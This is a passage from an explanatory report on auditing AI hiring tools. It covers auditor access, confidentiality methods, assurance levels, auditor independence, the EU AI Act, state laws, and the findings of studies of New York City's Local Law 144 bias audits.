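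Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, have audited companies' systems with and without permission. In 2016 they joined a lawsuit against the US government because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, which would break the sites' terms of service. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that such research was not a crime under the Act. A site can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with data from volunteers.

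The same year, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues published an audit of pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants with computer games. This time the company cooperated and let them read its source code. They confirmed that pymetrics checked its models against the four-fifths rule, as it claimed. But the company paid for the audit, some of its employees co-authored the paper, and the agreed questions didn't include whether the games predicted who would be good at the job. An outsider without permission could have asked that question but would have had little chance of answering it.

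Independent auditors can't order a company to do anything, but publishing their findings sometimes leads it to improve. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies whose facial analysis systems had done badly in *Gender Shades*. The systems' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the three companies improved partly because *Gender Shades* had named them.

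Regulators can have both deep access and the power to act. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets national authorities see the data a developer used to train and test a high-risk system, and also the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. Some regulators start with cooperation. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited developers of AI recruitment tools with their consent and published the results in 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. It made nearly 300 recommendations.

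### What each level of access allows

Each row below assumes that the auditor also has the access in the rows above it:

| Access | Stability tests | Fairness tests | What the auditor still can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Repeated runs, and changes of file format, wording or order | Paired tests, and selection rates for CVs the auditor supplies | How real applicants fared |
| Documents and staff | Whether anyone changed the model or cut-off during the tests | How the developer chose its fairness measures, and how often recruiters overrule the tool | Whether the documents are accurate |
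| Data | Performance on later months or other branches | Selection rates for real applicants, and error rates where outcomes are known | How the model reaches its scores |
| Model internals and training code | Self-consistency across retrained models | Which inputs stand in for race or sex, and what happens without them | What staff will do with the scores after release |

An auditor can run most tests of output stability with queries alone, as the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal showed. But testing 1,000 CVs under two names and running each version five times takes 10,000 queries, and an ordinary subscription may not allow that many.

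A company could also recognise the auditor's queries and treat them differently. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers uncovered the excess pollution by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An auditor who poses as a normal customer can likewise see how the system treats ordinary customers, at least until the company notices, which took Humantic AI a week.

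Documents and interviews can reveal choices that no query to the system would expose. If the developer tried 12 fairness measures and reported only the three it passed, the evidence is in old files and people's memories. An auditor can also ask which versions of the product exist. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may be right about a company's best-known system but miss a riskier one. For example, the CV tool's developer might sell a standard version that passes every test and a customised version, trained on one employer's past decisions, that nobody has tested.

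Auditors need access to data most when they check fairness. Invented CVs can only partly replace the records of real applicants, because the auditor has to guess how qualifications, career breaks and poor scans are distributed among men and women.

Access to the model itself can greatly reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. If a language model's verdict on a CV changes one time in ten, an auditor with ordinary access needs about 30 runs to be fairly sure of noticing. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities would find 90% for one answer and 10% for the other in a single run. This doesn't work as well for reasoning models, because their reasoning varies between runs. An auditor can read exactly how many points a simple point-scoring model deducts for a career break, but can't look up the effect of a career break among the billions of internal numbers in a large language model.

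### Access without handing over the data

Companies often refuse access because they fear that the auditor will leak their model or their customers' records. A similar problem arises when a company considers buying a competitor. It may need to see the competitor's prices, but shouldn't be able to use them if the deal falls through. The two companies can put the files in a "clean room", an isolated office or computer system, and admit only a "clean team" that takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI audits. Auditors could also work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops, and the company could divide the audit so that no single auditor sees everything.

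The auditor also has secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test CVs can adjust the tool to do well on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that companies should promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's material without consent. The auditor can also hide distinctive phrases in the test material. If a later model can complete these phrases, it was probably trained on the tests.

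A secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner, protects both the developer and the auditor. Both first check a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program inside. The developer then loads the model, and the auditor loads the test CVs. The program runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on, such as the number of men and women shortlisted. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

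Even totals can reveal something about a person. Suppose the auditor asks how many applicants a branch rejected, then asks again with one woman left out. If the total falls by one, the branch rejected her. The developer can refuse to release totals for fewer than, say, 20 people, but then the auditor gets no totals for the smallest groups.

An enclave also can't prove that the developer loaded the right files. If the developer had deleted the worst results beforehand, the calculation would still be secure, but its result would be wrong. The auditor can check for this by picking random entries from the original logs and confirming that they appear in the data. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as they do in other fields.

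### How much an audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models:

| Level | Duration | What the auditors see | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through queries, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
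| 2, moderate | Months | Logs, some training data, incident records and staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the areas they sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years | All models, data and important decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections and checks of the hardware by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

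They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits.

At levels 1 and 2, audits can find honest mistakes and careless work but are much less likely to detect deliberate fraud. This is a plausible judgement based on what auditors can see, not an experimental result. Suppose the CV tool's developer removes from its records the branch where women did worst. A level 1 auditor would calculate the selection rates correctly from the remaining records and report that the tool had passed. Level 2 auditors might find the missing records if they happened to compare that branch's logs with the data. Financial auditors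 have a similar problem, since the public tends to think an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

The levels cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Discrimination doesn't have its own category. Few developers of CV tools could afford even level 1, but any auditor can copy the basic idea at no cost by listing which facts they checked and which they accepted from the company.

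### When the audited company pays

A contracted auditor who fails a product may lose the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen had approved accounts that left out large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after revealing the omission. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about ten years. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years, EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about money that Wirecard said it held there. An AI auditor makes the same mistake by accepting a developer's summary of its test results without asking for the original logs.

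Brundage and colleagues cite both cases as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron's $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so this description doesn't fit the firm as a whole. Independence rules in other fields often treat dependence on one client as a concern when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and Enron's share was far below that. The pressure was on the partners and the Houston office that handled the account, so a useful limit would have to apply to partners and offices as well as to the firm.

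Disclosing the auditor's fee is the easiest remedy, but it helps only if a buyer or regulator acts on the information. Months before its collapse, Enron had published what it paid its auditor, Andersen. The auditor should also disclose the contract's terms, because a clause that lets the company block publication of the audit may matter more than the size of the fee.

Rotation prevents auditors from getting too close to a client. EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although countries can allow longer. US law requires a new lead partner every five years. But a new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning and may miss things that the old one knew. Few qualified people are available to rotate, and many experts on frontier AI have worked for the companies they would audit or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues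 would bar anyone who owns shares in a company from leading its audit but let them help if they disclose the shares.

Accreditation means that an outside body checks auditors' competence and can withdraw its approval. After Enron, the US Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of the state's new registration scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). High fees and paperwork could keep out small non-profits and academics, who carried out many of the best-known audits.

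Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, since anyone harmed by a negligent audit could sue. It may also make them charge more, promise less and avoid difficult systems. Punishing a large firm can reduce competition. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was convicted of obstructing justice, which reduced the world's five biggest accounting firms to four. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices.

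All these remedies leave the company paying an auditor of its choice. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

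The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change worked. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement about fairness. But an AI regulator could copy much of the design by charging developers a fee, choosing the auditor itself and repeating a sample of the tests. Developers could then no longer choose a specialist, and the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

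### Who assesses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, once its rules for such systems apply. Many people assume that an outsider carries it out. For most systems, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, assesses itself. The Act as passed in 2024 divides the work as follows:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
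|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration, courts and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the existing product law requires, often a notified body |

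A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, and also the trained model if it can't reach a verdict without it. It must be independent of the provider, but the provider chooses it and pays its fees. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

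The CV tool's developer can therefore declare that its own product meets the requirements. This saves money and time, and the developer knows the tool best. But nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before employers use it to screen applicants. Regulators can investigate later, and a false declaration can lead to a fine. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, partly because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are different.

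### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

A company can also hire a certifier to examine its AI management system, the policies and procedures it uses to develop or run AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for these systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers.

ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not advise a company on setting up a management system and then certify it. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not be those who carried out the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. The audit team has to understand AI technology and its risks, including its effects on people, and the certifier has to allow enough time for the audit. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against these requirements.

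These rules deal with some of the problems at Andersen, which sold Enron both audits and advice. However, the client still pays the certifier, and the certificate covers procedures rather than products. A certifier can confirm that the CV tool's developer has a procedure for testing bias and follows it, even if the certifier never submits a pair of CVs to the tool.

### California and Illinois

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of state-approved auditor called an independent verification organisation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can apply, what qualifies them and when they can lose their status. It must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Despite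 their name, these organisations are contracted auditors, because the companies they assess may pay them at market rates, though the fee can't depend on the result.

No company has to use one. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. An early draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its system was certified, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

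AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must sign and date their reports and must turn down work if a financial or personal interest could impair their judgement. They may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier versions also banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final summary doesn't mention this. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because the accountancy board already supervises them.

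Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This could include fairness in ordinary products, because California's discrimination rules apply to automated hiring tools. But those rules treat bias testing as evidence in a dispute and don't explicitly require it, so a firm that sells bias audits could argue that the tests are not "necessary for compliance" and that it doesn't have to register. The agency or the courts will have to decide whether such firms are covered.

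Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies to only a few companies and concerns catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with making weapons. It doesn't require the developer of a CV tool to have an audit, even if the tool runs on an audited company's model, and the model's audit isn't evidence that the tool is fair.

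### Does the profession exist yet?

The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813 because it considered the field too undeveloped for the state to approve auditors. Its members include Microsoft and Workday, which sells hiring software. In a letter to the bill's author, the group pointed out that auditors could be approved without minimum experience, a record of successful audits or independently validated methods. Customers and courts may trust a state-approved auditor anyway. The group also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case someone sued them. It would rather companies managed their own risks and carried out impact assessments. OpenAI, another member, publicly supported both California laws, according to Xinhua.

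Some advocates of stronger regulation share part of this concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what they should. It also warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people. It gives New York City's law on hiring tools as an example, because the law appears too narrow to change what employers do.

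One reply is that the auditing profession won't develop until someone needs it. US aviation leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought the industry couldn't grow without them. The US required drug makers to get approval before selling new medicines only after a toxic one killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Brundage and colleagues use such cases to argue for building an auditing system before a disaster. They also think firms can combine their skills, with a lead auditor taking responsibility and hiring specialists. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition likewise expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms.

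California's laws address some of the objection. The state has more than a year to write the criteria for verification organisations, and must follow existing auditing standards where practicable. The framework is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office emphasises. People already sell AI audits, so waiting wouldn't protect anyone from bad ones. AB 1405 will at least give customers somewhere to complain about a worthless report. But registration alone won't show that an auditor is competent, and the Business Software Alliance is right that SB 813 leaves the hardest questions to the agency.

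The objection also applies to some audits more than others. Labour economists have used paired tests for decades, and employers have calculated impact ratios since the 1970s. Many statisticians could run both on a CV tool after learning how the tool works. Auditors of catastrophic risk have much less experience, because the harm they are trying to prevent has never happened, so they can't check their predictions against past cases. Yet Illinois requires audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, while the developer of a CV tool in the EU may assess its own tool.

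## What New York City's required bias audits have shown

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely on a CV tool to have an outside auditor assess it and to publish the results. Neither the employer nor the developer can do the audit. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of these audits, and the state has examined how well the city enforces the law.

### What Local Law 144 requires

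New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

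The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed it with a rule in 2023. The law now covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same CV tool. One rejects everyone who scores below 70, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score the same weight as a work test and a reference, so it doesn't need one, even though a low score could still keep someone from getting the job.

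If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The groups are two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit has 23 ratios. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations left out because their sex or race was unknown.

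Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The city's 2023 rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, giving Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law does not require employers to act on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

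Auditors don't have to look at age or disability, or test whether the tool gives consistent scores or whether those scores predict job performance. A tool that scored everyone at random would do very well in this audit, because about half of every large group would score above the median. The two personality tests that Rhea and colleagues found unstable could also pass if their errors affected all groups equally.

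The median is also the wrong cutoff to use if the employer selects fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, the impact ratio for interviews, which is the one that matters to the applicants, is 0.25.

The rules on data are weakest when a tool is new. An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants the tool has assessed. An employer using the tool for the first time may rely on other employers' records, or on test data if there aren't enough records. If nobody has used the tool yet, the audit can only use test data, and DCWP has set no requirements for what test data should look like.

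### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. About five months after enforcement began, the students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside DCWP's definition. Some may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Others may never have heard of the law, or may have seen bad results and chosen not to publish them. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart or count how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

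An employer with bad audit results has a financial reason not to publish them. At $1,500 a day, the fines for using a tool unlawfully come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have treated groups similarly, but employers with worse results may also have been less likely to publish. The published audits therefore can't show how common bias is among all the tools in use.

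### What 116 audits contained

The largest study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for audit reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, and counting each combination of tool and job separately gave 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

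The city has no central register, so the researchers had to find each report themselves. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could check their data against it. The law requires employers to disclose when they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find this date for 86% of the audits. For 62%, they couldn't tell which job the tool was for.

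Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool being audited. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the impact ratios for large groups would be close to 1 however biased the real tool was. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

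In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. When Gerchick and colleagues examined each set of comparisons separately, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those sets, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

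The 53% figure can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. If 4% of ratios are low and an audit has 23 ratios, the average audit has about one low ratio. About half of all audits could therefore contain a low ratio even though most ratios look acceptable.

A low ratio may also be due to chance, especially in a small group. In the city's made-up example of a CV screener, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.90. The 0.79 is the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, and the auditor could leave it out, because the rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They still have to publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

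Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The rule compares each group with the group selected most often, so no impact ratio can be higher than 1. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. DCI Consulting Group did most of these audits, and its way of combining data sometimes made a different group the comparison group. Another auditor chose the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

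### What unknown applicants could change

Some applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left people out for this reason. In several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those counted.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much these people could matter. Let *s* be the number of people the tool selected from a group, *n* the number of known applicants in that group, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

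*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower figure is the selection rate if the tool rejected all of them, and the higher figure is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both by the top group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and the top group's selection rate was 0.5. The published ratio would be 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If all 50 were Black, the true ratio could be as low as (40/150)/0.5, or 0.53, if the tool rejected them all, and as high as (90/150)/0.5, or 1.2, if it selected them all. At 1.2, Black applicants would be the group selected most often.

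These limits assume that everyone who left the question blank was Black, which is very unlikely. The calculation also keeps the top group's rate at 0.5. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, and the share fell to 28%. They doubted this one too, because people who don't state their race may differ from those who do. Both percentages include ratios already below 0.8 in the published audits, so neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

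An employer could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because it knows whom the tool selected. The example looks quite different with that information:

| What is known or assumed about the 50 applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black, and the tool may have selected all or none of them | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Ten are Black, matching a fifth of known applicants, and the tool may have selected all or none of the ten | 0.73 | 0.91 |
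| Any number are Black, and the tool selected exactly 25 of the 50 | 0.64 | 1.04 |

In the last row, the worst case is that the 25 rejected people were Black and the 25 selected people were not, which gives (40/125)/0.5 = 0.64. The law requires auditors to publish only the number of people in the unknown category. Gerchick and colleagues want them to publish that category's selection rate too.

Missing data can make the impact ratio for a small group very uncertain. In the city's example of a CV screener, 250 people are of unknown sex or race. If they were all Native American women, the ratio for that group could be anything from 0.05 to 1.84. Auditors can't guess people's race from their names, because DCWP forbids inferred data in these audits.

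### The same results for different employers

An employer may publish an audit that combines records from several employers using the same tool, as long as it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The employers don't need to be hiring for the same kind of job.

Pooling employers' data can help if each has few applicants, but it can hide a large disparity at one of them. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. At nine of them, it selects 500 of each. The tenth uses a higher cut-off for a different job, and the tool selects 500 men and 250 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. In the combined data, the tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,750 of 10,000 women, so all ten employers, including the tenth, can publish an impact ratio of 0.95.

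Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. Some of the same results seemed to appear in audits of HireVue tools posted by the airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer, the retailer Burlington and the bank Citizens. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with duplicates. The researchers couldn't establish the cause in every case, but pooling data from several employers is a plausible explanation, and it is lawful. Even so, a JetBlue job applicant may learn little about JetBlue from the audit it posted.

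A new audit can also reuse old data. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Some of the other 12 reports may have come from employers that had stopped using the tool.

### What companies said about their results

News reports in 2023 said companies would have to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias. Some vendors made similar claims about their own audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit left out the number of applicants in each group and whether anyone's data was missing.

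Another company's audit used only test data, and its online dashboard marked every result green for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed anyone. The law sets no pass mark, so readers need to know who chose the one used in an audit.

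### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, on 2 December 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also found that DCWP hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

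Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers had posted the results. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. They say the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. In this review, DCWP therefore looked only at companies that had published an audit and could not have found any that had ignored the law completely.

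DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period, as Hoodline (2026) reports. One reason was that complaints were hard to make. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if every call reached DCWP, applicants would struggle to report violations because they can't see how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score.

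DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because DCWP had barely looked for violations. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to find out why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

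Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But much of its warning is about pricing and subscriptions, so hiring may not be the agency's priority. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing the laws the city already has, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

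New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill introduced in the spring would create an AI office with its own online complaint form, according to Hoodline. DCWP's web page on Local Law 144, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still refers employers to the 2023 rule.

### The case for the law, and how to improve it

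Without Local Law 144, almost none of this information would be public. Wright and colleagues point out that the EEOC would usually need a complaint before it saw figures like these. Now anyone can look up audit results by race for tools from 22 vendors, and Gerchick and colleagues have compiled them in a free dataset. No law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

The research institute Data & Society saw another advantage in the law while DCWP was still writing the rule. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as making employers account for how their systems behave towards the actual population of job seekers. Tests with invented CVs can't show that. The law has also brought auditors paying customers, and lawmakers elsewhere can learn from its mistakes. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially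 Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

Better drafting could fix many of the faults, as DCWP has already shown once. Its earlier proposals didn't require auditors to report the number of unknown applicants, but it added the requirement after public comments. Without that number, nobody could have calculated how much the missing data might matter. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit in a public register before using a tool, keep old audits available, and identify the version of the tool. They also want auditors to explain how they combined data and to measure gaps across the whole range of scores, so that the audit covers the cut-off the employer actually uses. The city could also require each employer to publish its own figures next to the pooled ones.

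Fixing null compliance would require changing the law's scope rules. The city could cover every tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Or it could require employers to file a signed statement explaining why a tool isn't covered. A missing audit would then help show whether an employer had complied, and DCWP could check the employer's explanation.

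One fault in the law became urgent in December 2026, when the EEOC voted to stop requiring yearly workforce reports. The law uses the categories in those reports to define the racial and ethnic groups that auditors must compare, instead of listing the groups itself. An employer could now argue that no required categories are left to test. A court might reject the argument, but the city could remove the doubt by writing the list into its own law.

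Other problems would remain even if the law were rewritten. Some applicants will always decline to state their race, and some groups will be too small for a reliable result. Adding age to the audits would be fairly simple, but adding disability would be harder, because many people don't disclose it and a tool that works for a deaf applicant may not work for a blind one. Checking whether scores predict good work would take months or years of records.

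A pass mark would give the audit results consequences. Illinois has instead banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment from January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), without setting a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule's. New York would need to settle whom its law covers before adopting a pass mark. If employers could still decide that for themselves, those with the worst results would have even more reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

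## Standards and documents that record compliance

Developers and deployers keep several kinds of records about an AI system, and standards and laws increasingly specify which ones. New York's published bias audits often don't show which job a tool was for, though the employers and developers presumably knew, and some had probably written it down. Auditors should test the claims in these records, since the people who write them usually have an interest in the result.

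### Records of the system itself

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet. They took the idea from electronics, where a datasheet describes how a component performs and under what conditions. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed the model card, a short description of a trained model that gives its test results separately for each group of people. A system card covers a whole product, such as a chatbot with its filters and instructions, though companies don't always distinguish between model cards and system cards.

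| Record | Contents | Usual author | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where the data came from, whom it covers, how people labelled it and which uses to avoid | Whoever assembled the data | Dates, sources and group sizes, by examining the data |
| Model card | Intended use, test data, measures and results by group | The model's developer | The results, by rerunning the tests |
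| System card | Tests and safeguards for a whole product | The product's developer | The results, if the same version is still available |
| Log | Time, version, input, output and any human override for each case | The software | Changes of version or cut-off, and how often staff overrule the system |
| Impact assessment | Who may suffer, how badly, and the planned safeguards | The developer or deployer | Whether the safeguards exist and work |

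Suppose the CV tool's datasheet states that the training data contains 40,000 applications to one firm, 31% of them from women. An auditor with the data can confirm this by counting. The datasheet may also state that experienced recruiters labelled the CVs as strong or weak. To check that, the auditor would have to interview the recruiters, or have other recruiters label a few hundred of the same CVs and see how often their labels match the original ones.

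Even a simple table of ages in a datasheet could show a developer a gap like the lack of older people in Barcelona Activa's records.

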